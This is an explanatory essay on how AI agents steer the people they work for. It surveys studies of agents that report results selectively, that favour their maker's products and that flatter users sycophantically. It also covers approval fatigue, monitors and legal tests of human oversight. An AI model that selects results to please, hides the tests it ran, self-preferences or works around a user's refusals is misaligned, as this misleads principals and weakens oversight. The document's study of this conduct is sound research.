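An agent can run many analyses and still give its principal a single result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) at Stanford recorded both the analyses that agents ran and the one they reported. They gave Claude Code agents a short paragraph stating a belief, such as support for or opposition to immigration, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses and then chose one of the 100 to report. They ran 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs on each of four questions, which covered immigration, coffee, social media and gut bacteria.

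Agents with opposite beliefs reported different results from the same data. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round. The gap grew from round to round as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when they chose what to report. Given almost the same small negative effect, an agent opposed to immigration might take it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while one in favour might attribute it to differences between countries and then adjust for them.

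An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final reports (86%). In a sample of 40, at least two of three human experts found no major error in 31 (78%), but the experts agreed only weakly with one another, so a pass from two of them is modest evidence that an analysis was sound. The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs. The reviewers saw a summary of the one reported analysis, much as a journal's readers would, and nothing about the other 99. A reviewer could therefore approve most reports from both sides without noticing that either side leaned.

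Miao and colleagues then used agents as the reference set for people. They pooled 4,392 agent analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, and located each human result within that range. If people reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results should fall among the most extreme 5%. Instead, 13.5% did, which they took as a sign of selective reporting. The same excess could arise if the agents' range was too narrow. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that did not appear among the agents', and an unusual method isn't necessarily biased.

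Other experiments suggest that a stated belief matters less than an instruction to find support for it. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran about 5,000 analyses at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University with four older models. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt openly encouraged a search for favourable results than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference. Bertran and colleagues fixed in advance which quantity every agent should estimate, so the agents had less room to choose than those in the Stanford experiment.

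Alizadeh and colleagues found that telling agents that they believed immigration weakens support for social policy changed some of their methods but not their average estimates. Telling Claude Code to select the results closest to that hypothesis raised the share of runs that declared support for it from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20. Claude Code did this mostly by not stating in advance what would count as support. A principal who read only the conclusions would have seen a near-complete reversal, even though the estimates as a whole barely changed.

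### Newer agents

The effect of assigned beliefs may be weaker in newer models. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the Stanford immigration experiment with the original prompts and a corrected version of the data. The results were much the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used at Stanford. Of the agents opposed to immigration, 13 of 18 reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of the 19 in favour reported a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

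These newer agents still reported results selectively. Gunsilius and colleagues created datasets about a fictional employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, then asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". A method fixed in advance would give a false positive about 5% of the time. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on 97 of 99 datasets, and three other models did so between 54% and 88% of the time. The request for a compelling finding explains part of this, but clients and managers make such requests too.

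To detect selection, Gunsilius and colleagues exploit the fact that an agent can repeat its work on different data. Their test has three steps:

- The agent analyses the full data and reports one analysis with its p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no effect.
- The researchers run the agent's code on many random subsets of the data and sort the subsets by whether the p-value is at most the original one (favourable) or higher (unfavourable).
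- Fresh copies of the agent analyse the subsets, and the researchers count how often they choose the original analysis again.

An agent that chose its method on the merits should choose it about equally often in both groups. If it chooses the method more often when the result looks good, the p-value overstates the evidence. Write p for the original p-value, a for the share of favourable subsets on which the agent repeats its choice, and b for the share of unfavourable ones. The corrected value is

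p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

Gunsilius and colleagues tried this on data from a well-known study of fast-food restaurants and the minimum wage in New Jersey. GPT-6-Luna had reported that a higher minimum wage raised employment, with a p-value of 0.025. The model repeated its choice on 12.6% of favourable subsets and 7.2% of unfavourable ones, so the corrected p-value is about 0.043. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selection on these data, but it reported false positives on 74% of the invented datasets. An agent that passes the test on one task may therefore fail it on another.

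The test can show that an agent picked its analysis for its result, but it doesn't identify the alternatives that would have served the principal better. The agents disclose some of this selection. In the experiment with invented data, three of the four models typically corrected for more than 300 tests somewhere in their reports. But the opening of the report gave the corrected figure for only 7% to 25% of the significant findings, so someone who read only the opening would usually see a striking result without learning that the agent had run hundreds of tests.

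An agent can also have leanings that nobody assigned. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) first measured which of several claims four agents thought more likely. Yang then gave the agents identical invented medical records, in which patients' exposure was described as a COVID-19 vaccine, as alcohol or only as "X", and asked whether it caused throat cancer. The agents also analysed election data labelled as American or Venezuelan, and forecasts of a war over Taiwan or Cyprus. In all three fields, they most often concluded in favour of a claim when they had already thought it likely.

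Using prior knowledge can be reasonable, since a good doctor would also want stronger evidence against a vaccine than against alcohol. But some agents also ran more analyses or chose different methods depending on the label, most clearly in the medical task. A principal who delegates a question to find out what her data show would not expect the label to affect which analyses she sees. Yang points out that nothing in the record of the decision reveals the agent's belief.

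### Software tools that reach the developer

Coding agents make similar selections when they build software. A developer who asks for a database may find that the agent has already installed one. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) collected 2,430 responses from Claude Code to open-ended requests such as "i need a database, what should i use". They work at Amplifying, which markets its findings partly to companies that sell such tools. The requests covered 20 kinds of tool and four small projects, and Ong and Vikati ran each with three Anthropic models. They identified a main choice in 2,073 responses.

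Claude Code picked Stripe for payments in 91% of cases and GitHub Actions for automatically testing and releasing code in 94%. Its most common choice overall, made in 252 responses, was to write the feature itself instead of using an outside product. Its choices often depended on the project. For hosting, it always picked Vercel for the JavaScript projects but usually picked Railway for the Python one.

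Ong and Vikati also recorded whether Claude Code recommended an unchosen option as an alternative or only mentioned it. MongoDB, a popular database, was never the main choice, but Claude Code recommended it as an alternative 17 times and mentioned it another 30 times. It mentioned Amazon's hosting service Amplify 24 times without recommending it. A developer who reads the full response can ask about MongoDB, but one who reviews only the resulting code will see only the database that the agent installed. In 136 of the 357 responses without an identifiable choice, the agent asked a clarifying question, for example about how much work a system would have to handle.

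These figures measure how concentrated the agent's choices are, not how many good options it omits. Ong and Vikati had no reference set of tools that experts would consider suitable for each project. If Stripe is the best choice for nearly all the projects, picking it 91% of the time is good advice. They acknowledge that they can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in the training data. Comparing Anthropic's models doesn't solve this problem, because all three had the same favourite in 18 of the 20 categories once Ong and Vikati separated the programming languages. They also used Claude Code to extract the choices from its own responses, which could have introduced errors.

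### Preference for the maker's own products

Concentration is more suspicious when the agent's maker owns the favoured product. *The Quiet Bundling*, an article in the newsletter Free Systems, describes how a teacher used Claude Code to build a "council" of five companies' models for a class on AI, and Claude Code made Claude the chairman. The teacher and colleagues then tested Claude Code and Codex on roughly 3,600 decisions.

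In one experiment, Claude Code and Codex had to add an AI feature to a program without instructions about whose model to use. Claude Code chose Anthropic's software more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. If developers accept whatever the agent writes, switching from Codex to Claude Code would raise Anthropic's share from almost nothing to over 80%. In another experiment, the agents designed systems for judging matters such as contract disputes and clinical trials, and had to choose a model as the judge. When free to choose any model, each agent nearly always chose its own maker's.

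The researchers also told each agent that its rival was better, citing made-up performance figures. Codex mostly switched to Anthropic's software, while Claude Code still chose Anthropic's 88% of the time. The same Claude model, used without the Claude Code program, chose Anthropic's software only 16% of the time. The difference was even larger when choosing a judge: despite a recommendation for a competitor, Claude Code chose Claude 92% of the time, compared with 7% for the model alone.

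The preference therefore seems to come mainly from the instructions and tools that Anthropic packages with the model. One of these describes when to use Anthropic's software, and Claude referred to it in its reasoning when it rejected the supposedly better rival. The researchers found no such reference in the judging tasks, so the cause there is less certain. Testing only the underlying model would not have revealed the preference. Neither would checking the agents' reviews of existing code for favouritism, because neither agent gave clearly higher marks to code labelled as its own maker's.

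The preference may sometimes suit the developer, since someone who uses Claude Code already deals with Anthropic and may find it convenient to buy from one company. Convenience is a weaker reason for making Claude the judge of a clinical trial. The experiments covered only two agents and 25 to 30 tasks of each kind, and they didn't test whether developers would notice the choice or object to it.

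### When a shorter list helps

Leaving options out can also improve decisions. A radiologist choosing among ten diagnoses may do better if a system removes the unlikely ones, provided that it rarely removes the right one. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can control how often that happens. The system scores every diagnosis in past cases where doctors know the answer, then finds the cutoff that would have kept the right diagnosis on the list in, for example, 95% of them. For a new patient, it lists the diagnoses that score above the cutoff, which might be one in an easy case and six in a hard one. If new patients resemble the old ones, about 95% of the lists will contain the right diagnosis.

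Suppose a radiologist is right 70% of the time on her own, and 80% of the time when she chooses from a list that contains the right diagnosis. If she must choose from the list, a system that includes the right diagnosis 95% of the time raises her accuracy to 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. One that includes it 85% of the time lowers her accuracy to 68%. The list helps only if it contains the right diagnosis more than 87.5% of the time. Her acceptance rate is 100% with both systems, so it can't be used to tell which one helps her.

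The method needs cases whose right answers eventually become known, so it can't set a cutoff for a choice between ten defensible statistical methods. Its guarantee is also an average over all patients. If a disease affects 3% of patients, the lists could omit it every time and still contain the right diagnosis for 95% of patients overall. A radiologist who agreed to work from the lists because of the 95% figure might change her mind if she learned this.

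## Usage records, interviews and court rulings on deployed AI

Companies that run AI agents have records of many people using the agents for their own work rather than for tasks set by researchers. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and concern its own products, including Claude Code. Anthropic has an interest in how the figures look, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying conversations because they are private.

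### Who gets credit for a decision

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, labeled each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and credited it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, from which Anthropic concluded that people decide what to build and the agent decides how.

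The classifier's scores match how many actions Claude took per prompt. Claude took about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Claude also took more actions per prompt for users whom the classifier rated as experts at their task (about 12, compared with five for novices), and the experts' sessions succeeded more often, so handing over a lot of work isn't a sign of weak control.

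The classifier may credit a user with a decision when she has only accepted Claude's recommendation. Suppose a shop owner asks Claude to speed up her website. Claude replies that it could compress the images, change the hosting company or rewrite the front page, and it recommends changing the host. She types "go with the second". The classifier would presumably credit her with a planning decision because she chose an approach. If Claude had recommended compressing the images, she might have chosen that instead, and the classifier would still have credited her. A 70% share could therefore occur whether Claude's steering had no effect on the decisions credited to users or a very large one.

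Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when Claude Code stopped work by itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of such stops). The analysts in Anthropic's randomised experiment made every choice themselves, so a classifier like this one could have credited them with decisions that random assignment had changed.

Classifying decisions as either planning or execution also obscures some important choices. Anthropic counts the choice of programming language as execution. A user may not care which file Claude edits, but her company could have to maintain a program in the chosen language for years.

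### Approvals and interruptions

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic collected these data when Claude Code asked for permission by default before acting. It takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A user who read every prompt would also approve 97% of them if 97% of the commands were harmless.

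The 97% approval rate also excludes actions that users had allowed in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and as of June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow some commands. If people mostly write rules for routine commands, the remaining prompts should be less routine, which would make the 97% rate more worrying.

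The 39% rejection rate suggests that users look harder when Claude asks about the direction of the work. But users may reject a plan just to ask for changes. If Claude revises each rejected plan and every version has the same 61% chance of approval, 94% of users will have accepted a plan by the third version. The acceptance rate therefore depends on whether one counts every version or only the final result, as with the votes on Oregon's school budgets.

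*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's figures, cites *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of more than 11,000 code reviews involving AI agents. As people used the agents for longer, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The commentary describes this as a trend toward rubber-stamping, but the changes may also reflect better agents or people learning which tasks to give them. The rate of defects later found in approved changes would help distinguish these explanations, because it would rise if reviewers had become careless while the quality of the code stayed the same.

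Anthropic's users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by Claude, which ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets both trends hopefully, as a change of method in which new users check each action beforehand and experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

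That change of method probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose that, regardless of experience, users interrupt one fixed share of turns when approval is automatic and another when it isn't, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval goes from 20% to 40% of sessions, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others. Some gap is likely, because a user who approves each step can refuse one instead of interrupting, but this gap seems too large. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

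The experienced users may also be different kinds of people from the newer ones. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the results in mid-February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Someone who uses an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Following the same users over time would separate a change in habits from a difference between people.

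Even if Anthropic is right about monitoring, few interruptions clearly correct the agent. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they add context or correct something in about 3% of turns. Users can also interrupt only over what they see, so an approach that Claude never raised can't prompt an interruption.

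Human involvement was also less common on harder work. Among requests through Anthropic's interface for other companies' software, people appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier used to detect human involvement sometimes reported it when there was none.

### What it means for an AI to lead

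In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, no human involvement. At level 4, Claude "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. By August, 26% of the work had reached that level, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at or above level 3, where AI does large parts of the work under close human direction.

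"Leads" is defined by how much of a task the AI carries out, not by whether it has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. A task could count as level 4 whether the researcher wrote the prompt after weeks of thought or took the idea from a list Claude gave her the day before. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system that identifies the problem itself appears only at level 5, which Claude has not reached in any area measured. The scale is therefore not designed to detect agenda-setting at the lower levels.

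Anthropic built the index from internal work records such as Slack messages, which may omit Claude's early suggestions. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

Figures released with the index show another way software determines what people see. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. Reviewers can judge those 50 well and still learn little about the other 99,950, because an automated system selected the 50. They could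 estimate how often the ranking misses something by reading a random sample of the rest.

### Conversations that distort judgement

Anthropic has also looked for damage to users' judgement in about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It counts a person as disempowered if talking to Claude makes her beliefs less accurate, moves her value judgements away from those she actually holds, or leads her to act in ways that don't fit her values. Anthropic could see only the conversations, so it measured their potential to disempower users. Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential in each conversation from "none" to "severe", where "severe" means that the AI's role is so extensive that it fundamentally compromises the user's own judgement.

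| Type of distortion | Example | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's diagnosis of her own rare disease without caveats | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | Claude tells a user what she should prioritise in her relationship | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | Claude drafts a confrontational message and the user sends it as written | 1 in 6,000 |

The examples illustrate each type, and not every such case would count as severe. Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Anthropic removed purely technical conversations, such as coding help, before the rating, so the study can't show whether coding agents steer engineers.

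These definitions cover one part of capture, in which a person ends up away from the choice she would make if well informed. They don't require the agent to have a leaning of its own, and often it seems to have had none. Distorted beliefs most often came from sycophancy, in which Claude endorsed what the user already thought. If Claude agrees with one woman that her husband is manipulative and with another that hers is blameless, simply because each believes it, both may end up further from the truth even though Claude favours neither conclusion. This is closer to pandering than to steering. The distorted value judgements could be closer to capture if, for example, Claude regularly told people to put self-protection before communication, whatever they cared about.

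Users mostly asked for this guidance, with questions such as "what should I do?", and accepted it with little resistance. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgement. Giving up judgement in this way is weaker than consent in the sense used here, because people who ask for advice haven't agreed to have their own suspicions repeated to them with more confidence.

Users' ratings don't reliably reflect the damage. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted on distorted values or on Claude's scripts, and some of these users expressed regret ("I should have listened to my intuition"). It stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Regret is about the best evidence a chat record can give of what a person would have chosen if well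 informed. But people also regret sound decisions that turn out badly, and someone who still holds a false belief sees no reason to regret acting on it.

### What practitioners read and what they skip

Click records don't show what a person was thinking when she approved something. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners directly, interviewing 18 between June and August 2026 and then surveying 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions.

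Of these respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" as the requests kept looking alike.

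Coding agents also display their reasoning as they work, and two-thirds of respondents said they check this or the agent's logs. But 42% sometimes cut these checks short or skip them because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee thought following the reasoning too closely defeats the purpose of having an agent, because the user becomes "more of a maintainer of AI". Another, with three hours to deliver something, reads nothing, tests whether the result works and ships it.

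The practitioners thus look more closely at actions that risk visible damage. They will probably read a request to delete a folder carefully. But when an agent picks one of two reasonable databases or statistical methods, it destroys nothing, and the permission prompt covers only installing a package or running a script. Someone could therefore read every request carefully and still leave the choice of approach to the agent.

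All of this is self-reported by volunteers, who may have stronger opinions about permissions than most developers. People may also overestimate how well they understand their agents. In the survey, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain it, described partial or no understanding.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that developers of agents shouldn't treat it as a preference. This matters most for systems that use past approvals to learn what to allow in future. If a tired user clicks "allow" 40 times on a Friday evening, such a system could start allowing similar actions without asking her.

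Refusals can also be misleading evidence of control. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits behind the refusals. An agent that looks for another way after a refusal is often doing what its user wants, but the reversion point (what happens if the user refuses) is then whatever the agent tries next. An investigator counting refusals would first have to check that the refused action didn't happen anyway.

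### When a score counts as the decision

Courts have to determine who made a decision, usually after someone has complained about the result, and they do so without running an experiment. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A defendant can therefore argue that a human made the final decision.

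In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on whether a credit agency makes a decision when it supplies a score to a lender (SCHUFA, C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

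The Court relied on evidence close to an acceptance rate. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank refused a consumer loan almost every time the score was too low. This measure of influence has the weakness described at the start, because a bank that studied each file by itself might have refused the same people. Written lending rules would be better evidence, and a comparison of how the bank treats similar files with different scores would be better still. The Court also had a practical reason for its answer. If only the bank had made a decision, the applicant would have had to ask the bank to explain a score it hadn't calculated, while the agency that could explain it would have owed her nothing under Article 22.

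The ruling treats an earlier step as the legal decision, the step at which the range of likely outcomes narrows. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that a system's authority often begins at this step, when it turns need into a predicted cost or merit into a score, and so shapes which options look realistic before anyone chooses. The legal test covers only some of these cases because it requires personal data and a significant effect on an individual, so it does not cover a coding agent that chooses a company's database.

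### Human involvement that counts

Organisations can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by involving a person in a decision, so regulators have specified what that person must do. In 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities adopted guidelines that require oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it.

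An investigator applying this standard would look at the reviewer's training and powers, what she could see, how long she spent on each case, and how often and why she departed from the system's output. As with the reviewers in the off-switch example, overrides are weak evidence unless they improved the decisions.

Two Dutch courts disagreed about evidence of human review when drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted this as sufficient. In 2023 the appeal court wanted proof of what the reviewers had contributed, and found that Uber hadn't shown their role to be much more than symbolic.

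Once it applies, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The natural evidence of compliance is technical documents, instructions, and tests of whether the controls work.

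That evidence concerns what an overseer could do. A system could have clear warnings and a working override that nobody uses, and a low override rate wouldn't by itself show a breach. The article also focuses on the output the overseer receives, so it is less suited to finding a good option that the system left out. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites a harsher view from Ben Green, who examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms in 2022. In his view, such oversight mainly creates compliance on paper and shifts the blame to whoever clicked "confirm".

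### Doctors who signed denials in batches

One issue in American lawsuits over health insurance is whether a doctor decided anything at all. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program checked each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it, and the doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. Cigna replied that the program was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment, and that the reviews took place after patients had received care.

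Patients sued in California, arguing that they were entitled to a doctor's judgement on whether their care was medically necessary. In 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead. The timing records are unusually strong evidence because no doctor can study a medical file in 1.2 seconds, whatever share of claims the doctor denies. The records don't show how many denials were wrong, or how many a careful doctor would have reversed.

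Cigna's doctors could argue that they had approved the list in advance and didn't need to apply it again for each patient. If so, they had delegated in the sense used here, because they knew and accepted how the program chose. But that would settle only the relationship between the doctors and the program. The patients claim that someone owed them an individual review, and they never agreed to go without one.

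A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns an algorithm that predicts how long elderly patients will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs say the insurer UnitedHealth used the predictions to cut off payment against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract continue. The policy documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the remaining claims require evidence of what the insurer promised and who actually decided.

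The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, although only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, fewer than one in 500 of all denials would have been overturned, so the system can look nearly faultless or nearly always wrong, depending on whether all denials or only appealed ones are counted. Neither figure gives the true error rate, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Estimating it would require a random sample of denials.

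The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. If the report is accurate, this instruction is better evidence of who decided than any count of approvals, because it left employees almost no discretion. They could depart from a 20-day prediction by only about five hours.

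## Tests of ways to keep the principal's judgement independent

An organisation can change its procedure before any lawsuit so that the principal does some of her thinking before the agent can influence it. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, mostly on people recruited online.

### Asking for the principal's view first

The simplest remedy is to have the principal write down her choice before she sees the recommendation. The transport minister would note "repair" or "replace" and how sure she was, and only then open the engineer's paper. This takes a few minutes, and without it an investigator can't tell when her first view differed from the advice. He needs those cases because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the two agree.

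Recording a view does much less to protect it. When the agent argued for the other option, Anthropic's analysts still reversed 60% of the preferences they had stated. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own assessment moved about halfway to an AI system's assessment (a weight of advice of 0.51), and they relied on the system more under time pressure. As with human advisers, moving halfway isn't necessarily a mistake.

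Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true and record a first answer. In half of the sessions, a single AI adviser then argued for a randomly assigned answer. Based on their session counts, 84% of final answers were correct when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued against the truth. This steering effect of about 47 percentage points is close to the 53 points for analysts who had stated a preference. People whose first answer was correct abandoned it about half the time when the adviser argued against it.

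A first view may hold up better if the person is confident in it, so a minister who writes "repair" only because the form requires an answer may gain little protection from doing so. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58. If 60% of people at one level of confidence switched, about 47% would switch at the next. But the cases came from only 27 participants, and confident people may also have had better reasons for their answers.

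### Making approval harder

Other procedures make the principal think before she can approve. Researchers call them cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

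When the system named the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the three forcing designs. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But 49% of people with no AI found it on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all questions, including those the system got right, forcing made no detectable difference to accuracy. Deciding first was not detectably better than waiting 30 seconds.

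People also found the forcing designs more complex. When the system was wrong, only participants who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. A busy minister who dislikes detail might therefore benefit least from the procedure, despite needing it most.

Later work applied the idea to plans, which coding agents often present for approval. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the drafts, participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, questions about what would happen if a step changed, both kinds, or neither.

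People who were asked about assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often. They did significantly better than those who got the "what if" questions, but not than those who got no questions. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the order reversed, and the assumptions group's odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half those of the group without questions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions, but these results give little reason to think it is better than asking nothing.

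An organisation could also require the principal to give her reasons in writing, but she may copy them from the agent, as most of Anthropic's analysts did, knowingly or not. Asking her for the best argument for the option she is about to reject might reveal more. If she can't give one, she has probably heard only one side.

### Hearing both sides

An agent can argue the other side itself. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could consult an AI model that they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

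Reading both arguments made people less inclined to adopt the model's own answer, even when it was right. Someone who began 50% sure of that answer would have ended about 74% sure on average, compared with 83% without the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. But they showed no clear gain in accuracy overall (73%, against 69% without them), and neither group beat the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. The confidence of people who had read both arguments was also a worse guide to whether they were right.

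In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. Researchers in AI safety hope debate will let people supervise systems that know more than they do, because each side has a reason to expose the other's errors. They often compare debate with "consultancy", in which one system argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. Rahman and colleagues' single adviser was a consultant of this kind.

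*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. In the 2023 experiment, human judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When they had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

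Two later experiments recorded people's beliefs beforehand. In Rahman and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate and fell from 61% to 60% after a consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used unfamiliar scientific topics and chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate and fell from 51% to 49% after a consultancy.

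The second comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. The final gap is only 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points, based on the roughly 92 and 80 judges that the published percentages imply were in the two groups.

Consultancy also does badly partly because the experimental design makes the consultant wrong half the time. With Rahman and colleagues' figures, a consultant that was right a share r of the time would produce an accuracy of 37 + 47r per cent, which reaches debate's 70% when r is about 0.7. If people responded to it in the same way, a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would serve them better than a debate. Debate is most useful when the principal doesn't know how reliable her adviser is, or has reason to think it favours one side.

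Debate may also become less useful as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four games that test oversight, in which debate did best but every method worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger. Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model doesn't reliably solve this. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could have been due to chance.

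When Carro and colleagues combined the separate votes of people who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 43% to 63%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy. A board that hears both sides might therefore do well to vote before its members discuss the question.

### Multiple advocacy

Alexander George, a political scientist, proposed a similar arrangement for American presidents in 1972. Under what he called multiple advocacy, officials who favoured different policies would argue for them in front of the president. A neutral custodian, such as the national security adviser, would make sure that every serious option had a capable advocate. George thought this would work only if the advocates had roughly equal resources, the president took part, and there was enough time for debate.

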